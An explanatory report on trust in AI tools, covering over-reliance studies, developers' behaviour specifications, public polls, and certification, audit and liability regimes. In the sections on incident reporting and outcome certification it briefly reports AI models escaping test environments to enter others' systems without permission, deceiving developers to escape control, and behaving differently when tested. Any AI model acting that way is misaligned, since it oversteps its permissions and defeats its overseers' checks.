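The AI search engine in the experiment by Kim and colleagues linked to its sources, which is a kind of explanation that users can check. Participants said they had based their answers on reading the linked sources about two thirds of the time, but they clicked a link only about a third of the time. Some apparently counted reading the titles as reading the sources. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right. A hospital that wants to know whether explanations work should therefore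 record what staff open and whether they then catch more errors.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to hide the tool's suggestion until the nurse has entered her own. She can then compare the two, and a surprising suggestion may prompt her to look again. Ventura and colleagues summarise earlier research in which this procedure reduced over-reliance. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropout, however, people who decided first accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions.

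The difference may depend on how much people know about the task. An experienced nurse's first impression of a patient is evidence, but someone guessing whether an unfamiliar student will graduate may have little confidence in the guess and abandon it easily. This explanation is tentative because the two findings come from different tasks and procedures.

Deciding first is not enough by itself. All participants in the experiments on logic puzzles and city photographs decided first, and misleading confidence scores still influenced them. Without a comparison group that skipped this step, the experiments cannot show how much it helped.

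Independent assessment also takes time. If each one takes two minutes, the nurse would spend ten hours a month on them for 300 suggestions. The hospital could require them only where an error would be serious, or for a random sample of patients. Even a sample would give the hospital the nurse's initial answers, which it needs to calculate how often she switches to the tool's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

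### What developers ask of their models

All these measures depend partly on the system. If a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, its wording doesn't help users decide what to check. Two leading developers have published documents describing how they want their models to behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It allows reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their programming may not be.

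Askell and colleagues compare an AI that gives information and advice to a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people sensibly depend on without verifying everything. They consider such dependence healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust in it would change with its reliability. By this standard, the nurse's dependence on the triage tool would be unhealthy, however good the tool is now, if she would keep accepting its suggestions after an update made it worse.

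The constitution also asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It discourages unnecessary caveats too, which is compatible with acknowledging uncertainty because users couldn't tell which answers to doubt if every answer had a caveat.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose first version listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a later version, classes expressing uncertainty as a guideline, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override guidelines. The October 2025 version named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified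 how models should handle false premises in a user's question.

Commercial pressure may work against these aims. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges helped people answer correctly but made them less inclined to use the system. Participants in the logic-puzzle experiment rated advice as more useful when its label was high. A provider could therefore lose users by making its product express doubt more accurately. According to its March 2026 release notes, GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". Whether that helps users depends on which caveats were removed.

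Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their models may not always behave as intended. Askell and colleagues write that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's Spec as a public framework for how models should behave. OpenAI adds that the Spec is partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way perfectly.

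Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They wrote 596 test prompts covering the Spec's rules for text conversations and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two models from March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, complied in 84% and 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are mostly simple and the scores do not reflect how often each situation arises in real use. OpenAI has since released newer models.

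These percentages cover everything from following instructions to handling sensitive topics, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for expressing uncertainty. A model could score 87% overall and still sound too sure of its wrong answers. To check for this, testers would have to collect many answers, record how confident each one sounds, and compare that confidence with how often the answers are right. The test would be most useful to the nurse if it used patients like hers.

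## Why do people use AI tools made by companies they distrust?

About half of US adults (49%) use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and about a quarter use one every day. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. The share of users was 33% in 2024, but Pew asked then whether people had ever used a chatbot. That would include anyone who had tried one and stopped, so current use may have grown by more than the rise from 33% to 49% suggests.

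Most Americans nevertheless distrust the companies that make these tools. The table below compares Pew's figures with those from YouGov (2026), a CNN poll described in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), and two surveys by the Quinnipiac University Poll, one from March (2026) and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September.

| What people judged | Result | Source |
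|---|---|---|
| Information generated by AI | 76% trust it only some of the time or hardly ever | Quinnipiac University Poll, March |
| AI in general | 58% trust it not much or not at all | YouGov |
| Whether AI companies will do what is best for users | 69% trust them "a little" or "not at all" | CNN, in ABC News |
| Whether US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
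| The leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or no trust | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Whether the US government will regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
| AI's effect on society over the next 20 years | 40% expect it to be negative, 16% positive | Gottfried and colleagues |

These percentages measure different attitudes. Someone who trusts AI-generated information only some of the time may understand it well, since the same tool can be reliable on one task and poor on another. A forecast about society is also different from a judgement of a product. The percentages also depend on which answers are counted. CNN's 69% includes people with "a little" trust in the companies, while Pew's 59% leaves out those with "some" confidence.

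Quinnipiac's polls suggest that close to half of Americans or more have used AI tools and distrust the people who run the companies, unless opinion shifted a lot between the polls. In March, 27% said they had never used AI tools, so up to 73% had. In September, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Pew's survey allows for a much smaller overlap. If 49% use chatbots and 59% lack confidence in the companies, as few as 8% of adults might do both, and wide use could coexist with low trust because the users and the distrustful are mostly different people.

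In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most also have a negative opinion of AI firms, and Hale (2026) puts the share at three in five in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Many people also buy from tobacco and gambling firms, which are far more unpopular than AI firms.

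Confidence that regulators keep AI companies in check can't explain why most users are comfortable with products from companies they distrust. Only 5% of Americans told Pew that they had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. That confidence seems to depend partly on who governs. Between 2024 and 2026, when a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, lack of confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

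### Uses that need little trust

People need little trust to use a tool when they have little to lose, and many uses of chatbots carry little risk. In Pew's survey, 86% of chatbot users use them to search for information, 51% for fun and 48% to create or edit images or videos. Britons also seem to keep final decisions for themselves. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 72% of UK adults said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, and only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions.

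Low stakes can't explain all of this use, though, because 42% of chatbot users in Pew's survey ask for medical advice and 20% for emotional support or advice. Pew did not ask how serious the medical questions were, and they probably ranged from sore throats to lumps.

Users can also protect themselves by checking what AI tools tell them. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, half of the people who encounter AI-generated search answers say they trust them. Many say they verify answers about health and politics elsewhere, but only a third consistently click through to the sources, and 28% rarely or never do. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that two thirds of the employees who used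 AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it.

People's belief that they could catch an error may matter more than whether they check. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), an analysis of consumer surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, finds that AI is one of the industries Americans distrust most, yet most consumers trust themselves to use it. In Pew's survey, 37% of chatbot users were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, and another 46% were somewhat confident. People who think they can spot a bad answer don't need much faith in the company that supplied it. They may be wrong about their skill, and KFF's poll on health information did not rule this out. Spotting errors also doesn't protect their data, which 71% of Americans expect AI to make less secure.

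### Judging the tool apart from its maker

People can think a chatbot is useful and its maker is greedy without contradiction. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of US adults thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power. But 68% thought the companies were trying to make tasks easier for people. At least 46% therefore thought the companies were trying both to make tasks easier and to replace workers.

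Users' own experience is mostly good. In Pew's survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped their productivity and 58% said chatbots helped keep them informed. People are much warier of AI when a task involves value judgments. Only 23% of Americans surveyed by YouGov (2026) in spring 2026 said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

It is less clear that people trust the tools more than their makers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that they do, but in the American polls the gap depends heavily on question wording. The shares who distrust AI in general (58%) and who lack confidence in the companies (59%) are nearly equal. A sound comparison would ask the same users matching questions about a tool and its maker.

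Someone who distrusts "AI companies" may also make an exception for the one whose product they use. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the United States (Axios, 2026). Axios also reports a growing partisan gap in OpenAI's score, which was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. A good reputation does not necessarily bring users. In Pew's survey, 6% of adults used Anthropic's Claude and 44% used ChatGPT.

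### Having little choice

In Luhmann's terms, people who see no alternative may have confidence but not trust, and some people use AI without having chosen to, so their use doesn't show trust. Pew found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Whether people see these summaries depends largely on what search companies offer. The Reuters Institute found that 70% of people in Argentina had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, compared with 29% in France, where Google's AI overviews were not available.

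People can even use a technology they would rather abolish. TechRadar's *It's not just you* describes YouGov data in which 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI if they could. The share was 55% among 18- to 24-year-olds, although young people are typically the heaviest users. A student, for example, may wish that nobody had chatbots but still use one because everybody else on the course does.

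Resignation probably also plays a part, but there is little evidence for it. Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* lists apathy or resignation among the reasons some British consumers are unconcerned about these issues, which does not show why concerned people keep using AI tools.

Most people aren't forced to use AI tools. Half of US adults don't use chatbots, and distrust is part of the reason. Among non-users in Pew's survey, 60% said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited worry about how their personal information would be used, and 45% cited doubts about accuracy. Distrust also seems to limit how much people use AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* links people's anxiety about the tools to worries about security and privacy.

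At work, an employer may choose the AI tool. Our nurse uses the triage tool because the hospital requires it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans using AI daily at their workplace rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it there fell from 58% to 45%. NORC links the growth to employers introducing AI tools. These figures do not distinguish employees who were required to use AI from those who were offered it, and some may welcome the new software. Gillespie and colleagues come closer to measuring pressure to use AI. About half of the employees they surveyed feared being left behind if they did not use it.

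### Do people trust AI more because they use it?

Frequent users trust AI more than occasional users do. YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms?* reports that 59% of people who used AI more than six times a week trusted its output somewhat or completely, compared with 24% of those who used it less than once a week. YouGov suggests that familiarity may be part of the cause. In a US survey, YouGov found that 82% of avid users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. The institute calls this a self-reinforcing spiral in which trust leads to use, which in turn leads to trust.

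Comparisons like these can't show whether the spiral exists, because people decide for themselves how much to use AI. Suppose that 40 of 100 people trust AI's output, 60 don't, and none of them ever changes their mind. If 28 of the 40 become heavy users but only 18 of the 60 do, then 61% of the heavy users will trust the output, compared with 22% of the light users. Those are almost exactly the British figures, even though use has no effect on trust in this example.

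People disappointed by AI may also stop using it, which would make the remaining heavy users look more trusting. Jobs could have a similar effect, since the Tony Blair Institute found more confidence in AI among workers in technology and professional services, who may also have more opportunities to use it. Surveys of the same people before and after they started using AI would be better evidence.

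Trends over time give the familiarity theory little support. Laughlin reports that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened while use kept rising. According to Gallup (2026), Americans' attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest change among young adults. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, who use chatbots much less. Using a tool may still build trust in it, since bad news about AI could have outweighed the effect of good experiences. A person may well come to trust a chatbot's answers while growing more worried about chatbots' effect on the job market.

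Heavy users of AI seem to think better of the companies that make it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more. Among the public, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive of an AI company, and 40% were not sure. Among daily users, the same share chose their member of Congress, but 44% chose the executive and fewer were unsure. Because the question was comparative, someone could choose the executive while trusting neither.

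### Differences between countries

Across the 47 countries surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. That willingness was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). Laughlin likewise finds distrust concentrated in rich English-speaking countries, and high net trust in much of Asia, Africa and South America. The Reuters Institute's results partly fit this pattern, since Britain was the only one of its six countries where people who trusted ChatGPT did not outnumber those who distrusted it. American and British polls are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world.

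One proposed explanation is that people use AI in place of other people they distrust. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) combined the Melbourne and KPMG data with the World Values Survey for 38 countries. In countries where people trusted one another less, they tended to trust AI more (a correlation of −0.35). On this view, a citizen who expects an official to ask for a bribe may prefer to use software.

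The correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between countries. It compares countries rather than individuals, so the people who trust AI in a low-trust country may be the same people who trust their neighbours. National income might also explain the pattern, because people in richer countries tend to trust one another more, and Gillespie and colleagues found that they trust AI less. The substitution theory must also explain why someone who distrusts people and institutions would trust a system that a company built and an office operates. One possible explanation is that they don't think of the company at all.

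### Trust in people who use AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing the use of AI for a task affects trust. Evaluators consistently placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI, including professors, supervisors, analysts and designers, than in people who disclosed nothing.

Schilke and Reimann attribute this penalty for disclosing AI use to legitimacy, because evaluators saw the work as less in line with how such work should be done. The penalty appeared with different wordings of the disclosure, and whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. So a patient might consider the triage tool excellent and still think less of a doctor who admits to using a chatbot to write a discharge letter.

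Evaluators were even harsher when a third party exposed the use of AI, but hiding it may still preserve more trust on average than disclosing it. Suppose that disclosure would lower a client's trust in a consultant by 10 points and exposure would lower it by 15. If she cares only about trust, keeping quiet is the better choice unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Many employees seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Fear of judgement does much less to stop people from using AI at all. Only 3% of the non-users in Pew's survey called it a major reason for not using it.

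## What do AI certificates, audits and laws actually guarantee?

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but how much such standards guarantee depends on what somebody examines. With a triage tool, an assessor could look at any of four things:

- *The management process*: whether the provider has a procedure for testing updates, and follows it.
- *The model*: how often it is right on a set of stored cases.
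- *The deployed product*: how well it works in this hospital, with these nurses and patients.
- *Outcomes*: whether patients fare better than they would have without it.

Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. A strong model, for example, helps little if nurses rarely log in to see its suggestions.

The table compares the main schemes. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that an EU government has authorised to check products. The last four rows concern frontier developers, which train the largest general-purpose AI models.

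| Scheme | What somebody examines | Who examines it | Who pays | How often | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management process | A certification body | The organisation | Yearly visits, full re-audit every three years | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Product documents and quality management | The provider | The provider | Before sale and after a substantial change | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, removal from the market |
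| EU AI Act, outside assessment | The same | A notified body | The provider | Certificates last at most four or five years | The same, plus loss of the certificate |
| EU medical-device law | Technical and clinical evidence, and quality management | A notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | The maker | Yearly audits, certificates last at most five years | Loss of the certificate, recall |
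| California's SB 53 | No outside audit | The developer reviews its own safety framework | The developer | Yearly | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside audit | The developer reviews its own safety framework | The developer | Yearly, from 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's own framework and with disclosure rules | An independent auditor | The developer | Yearly, from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
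| White House Accord | Whether the developer's internal controls work | An outside auditor | The developer | No fixed interval | No legal penalty |

### From standard to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. DQS, which sells certification, describes the process in *ISO 42001 explained*. Auditors assess the applicant in two stages. According to Sprinto, a compliance-software company, they review documents in the first and carry out the main audit in the second. If the applicant meets the standard, the certification body issues a certificate, returns for surveillance audits, and repeats the full audit after three years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime.

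IEC (2025), one of the two organisations behind the standard, classes this certification as third-party assessment because the certifier is neither the seller nor the buyer, although the seller pays for it.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In November 2025, the certifier BSI announced that the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had approved it to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 2025). Accreditors judge certifiers partly against another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). Under one of its rules, listed in the Indian accreditor NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a certifier may not sell its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. A certificate from early 2025 predates these rules.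 Some certifiers have no accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditor's name as well as the certifier's.

Shapiro described a regress in which every guardian needs another guardian. It ends with accreditors, who mostly check each other. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists peer assessors among its users.

None of these bodies has to measure how often a model is right. A provider could set a target of catching 90% of emergencies, record it, monitor its results and act whenever they fell short. It could in principle earn the certificate while its tool missed one emergency in ten.

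### What one certificate covers

Suppose the manager who bought the triage tool has a certificate with this entry: "ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Development and support of clinical decision software, Leeds office. Issued 2 March 2026, valid until 1 March 2029."

The scope is an activity at one office. If a team in another city trains the model, the auditors may never have visited that team. Auditors also work from samples, so they may have checked the records of a different product the Leeds office makes. And the certificate covers the provider, not how the hospital trains its nurses or handles their complaints.

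The certificate lists the edition of the standard, 2023, but not the version of the tool. Suppose the tool was at version 4.1 when the auditors came and Monday's update brought it to 4.6. The certificate remains valid because it confirms that the company has a way of managing updates, not that this update went well.

In December 2026, the auditors' evidence is also at least nine months old, and the certifier may have suspended the certificate since then. The manager's copy wouldn't show a suspension, but she can check with the certifier.

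The certificate also omits the tool's error rate, for infants or anyone else, and the faults that the auditors found and the company promised to correct. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out some of the standard's controls if it explains why in a statement of applicability. The manager should ask for that statement, the latest audit report and a validation study with separate results for infants. The provider may refuse to share the audit report, but she can take the refusal into account when judging the tool.

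### When the EU lets providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act regulates products as well as companies. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and their providers to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the type of system determines who does the assessment:

- For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, the provider assesses itself.
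- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied officially recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in those laws.

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the product as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Cooley (2026), a law firm, cites the Act's conformity assessments as part of a worldwide push for verified compliance. That description fits the cases that need a notified body, but in many others the CE mark rests on the provider's own declaration, and the provider can be fined if the declaration is false.

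An assessment lapses when the provider substantially modifies the system, but an ordinary update may not count as a substantial modification. The high-risk duties have not started yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

### Medical devices

A triage tool that counts as a medical device is already subject to stricter rules. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could kill. Makers can generally assess only class I devices themselves, so the maker of a triage tool would normally need a notified body to assess it.

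The maker must also submit a clinical evaluation, which weighs the evidence of the device's benefits to patients against its risks. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI Act requires such an evaluation. The notified body then audits the maker at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

The evidence behind a medical device's certificate may come partly from studies of a similar device, and it concerns the use the maker intended. A certificate for a tool intended for adults is no guide to how well it works for infants. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside medical device rules if its provider does not offer it for medical purposes, even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

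### Frontier developers

American state laws on frontier developers deal with catastrophes. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot that gave a thousand people bad advice about chest pain would not meet this definition, even if more than 50 of them died.

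California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier AI developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which follows it closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but neither requires them to hire an outsider to check whether they follow it.

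Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosures, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever material the job reasonably requires, but the developer may insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies.

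The audit's main limit is that the developer writes the framework. The framework has to cover certain topics, such as how the company defines its risk thresholds, but the Act does not set those thresholds. A developer with lax thresholds could pass its audit while a stricter competitor fails. The audit also does not cover the Act's sections on incident reports and whistleblowers.

The public will see a summary and a redacted report. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy too, although Cooley's summary of the law suggests they receive the full report. The developer can redact material for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but must describe and justify the redactions. A bad report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general would have to sue, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

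It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the law requires auditors to be competent but not licensed, and that no professional body exists to discipline bad ones. Accounting firms know how to audit and can hire technical experts, but they would have to build that expertise into an auditing method that meets the law's standards. Specialist AI laboratories already have the expertise but usually test models instead of auditing compliance. Both writers co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they stand to gain from the profession they call for. They also overstate one obstacle when they argue that the law rules out laboratories with research ties to developers. The law forbids financial interests, and not every research tie involves one.

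The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

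The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They may therefore hire auditors a month before they settle the standards the auditors should measure them against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

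On paper, the Accord sets a higher standard than Illinois does, since its auditors are to judge whether controls work and not only whether a company followed its own plan. But the public may never see the findings, so it can't rely on them. A separate federal scheme for voluntary reviews of frontier models has a similar weakness, because outsiders can't tell what a model has passed unless the framework for those reviews is published. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

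### Accountability when something goes wrong

Certificates and audits offer evidence before harm happens, while accountability gives injured people a remedy afterwards. Providers and hospitals that expect to pay for injuries also have a reason to be careful, even where nobody has tested the tool.

The strength of that reason depends on how often injured people win compensation. Suppose a provider could spend €200,000 testing its triage tool on infants, and the test would prevent ten injuries that cost €50,000 each, or €500,000 in total. If only three in ten injured families won compensation, skipping the test would cost the provider €150,000, so a provider that cared only about money would skip it. If five in ten won, skipping it would cost €250,000, and the same provider would run the test.

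Victims of faulty software have often struggled to prove their case because the evidence sits on the provider's computers. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 is meant to make this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not negligence. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help the injured person's case even if the provider had assessed its own compliance. Providers remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce.

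Only the Illinois attorney general can sue under SB 315, but the Act leaves people's rights under other laws intact. It may also affect lawsuits indirectly. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become evidence against them and "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in audits. The prospect of liability can make companies safer but also less willing to let auditors put their findings in writing.

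Incident reporting can help reveal failures that individual users would miss. A nurse sees only her own patients, while a regulator with reports from a hundred hospitals may notice that a tool fails on feverish infants. EU law requires medical device makers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies.

How laws define a reportable incident matters more than how quickly frontier developers must report it. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois counts only three kinds of incident: deaths or injuries caused by stolen or tampered models or by loss of control; catastrophic harm; and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe.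 In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. Illinois would not require a report of a similar break-in if it injured nobody, caused no catastrophic harm and involved no such deception. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2029.

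Some people want a decision reversed more than they want compensation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest certain important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as refusing an online loan application, and to have a human review them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Similar reasoning could apply to a computer's triage rankings, even though a nurse approves each one, if the nurse accepts every suggestion on a crowded Saturday night.

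The right helps a loan applicant, who can apply again, more than a patient whose condition worsens while he waits. It also does little for somebody who doesn't know a computer was involved. The AI Act will require deployers of the listed high-risk systems to tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, so the patient in the corridor would at least know there was something to contest.

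### Certifying outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a voluntary certificate based on what happens to people after an organisation deploys an AI system. It compares ten existing schemes, from UNESCO's guidance to Microsoft's software tools, and concludes that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. ISO/IEC 42001 scored lowest for impact. The comparison omits medical-device law, which does require evidence of benefit, so the gap is wider for hiring software or chatbots than for a triage tool.

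Under the proposal, an independent body would evaluate deployed systems for as long as they are in use and publish results that buyers could compare. Providers could earn the certificate's lowest tier with evidence that many already collect, such as safety tests and incident records, but each higher tier would require stronger evidence of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow the tiers from LEED, a rating system for green buildings, and expect the certificate to spread as SOC 2 did. SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customers' data, became almost compulsory once large buyers began to ask for it.

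The Digital Trust Council published the paper, and one of the 17 authors is affiliated with the council. The paper endorses no particular scheme, but an organisation that promotes certification could gain influence or business if buyers start to demand it. That is a reason to look closely at how the paper answers objections.

On measurement, Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that AI companies already produce much of the evidence, so assessors need only standardise and verify it. But most of the evidence they list is pre-release tests, monitoring logs and internal documents. Elsewhere they argue that pre-release tests cannot show real-world outcomes, and that capable models may detect a test and behave differently. Their reply is therefore a much stronger argument for the lowest tier, which would resemble existing schemes, than for the higher tiers.

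Evidence of outcomes is hard to get because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the triage tool reduces the share of emergency patients who wait dangerously long from 3% to 2%. A trial would need about 3,800 emergency patients with the tool and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the trial ended, the provider might have released several new versions, and the assessors would have to decide whether the result still applied to the one on sale.

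The proposal also raises a question of legitimacy, because somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. A tool may shorten the average wait by making a few very sick people wait longer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define benefit, but they do not explain who would speak for a hospital's patients or what would happen if patients disagreed. They accept that legislation has more democratic authority than a private certificate, and see certification as a supplement that can move faster.

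In June 2026, Connecticut approved a pilot in which independent organisations will assess AI systems against goals that the state defines. This lets elected officials decide what to measure, but it does not make measuring cheaper. A legislature that wanted evidence of outcomes would have to decide who pays for the trials.

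## Do certificates and labels make trust more accurate?

The manager who bought the triage tool can ask its provider for audit reports. Most people see only something like a seal on a website or a label beside a product's name, which tells them that the AI system has passed some examination. A label may lead people to trust a system more, but it makes their trust more accurate only if it helps them tell good systems from bad ones. Most experiments have tested how labels affect the level of trust, which requires only a label and a questionnaire. Testing whether labels make trust more accurate also requires systems that differ in quality.

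Even a perfect label can't tell a nurse which of today's suggestions are wrong, because it is the same for all of them.

### Do labels raise trust?

In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a sample of 302 chosen to match the census. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. The labels did more to address worries about data, such as privacy, than worries about how well the AI performed.

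*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI. In the second experiment, one version of the label also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by the European Commission's expert group. The third experiment used this longer label with a representative British sample and compared MyJob with a low-stakes system that recommended music. Participants rated their trust on scales from 1 to 7.

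| Participants | System and label | Rise in trust in its competence | Rise in trust in its goodwill and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly in Germany | MyJob, simple label | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 232, mostly in Germany | MyJob, simple label | 2.06 | 1.53 |
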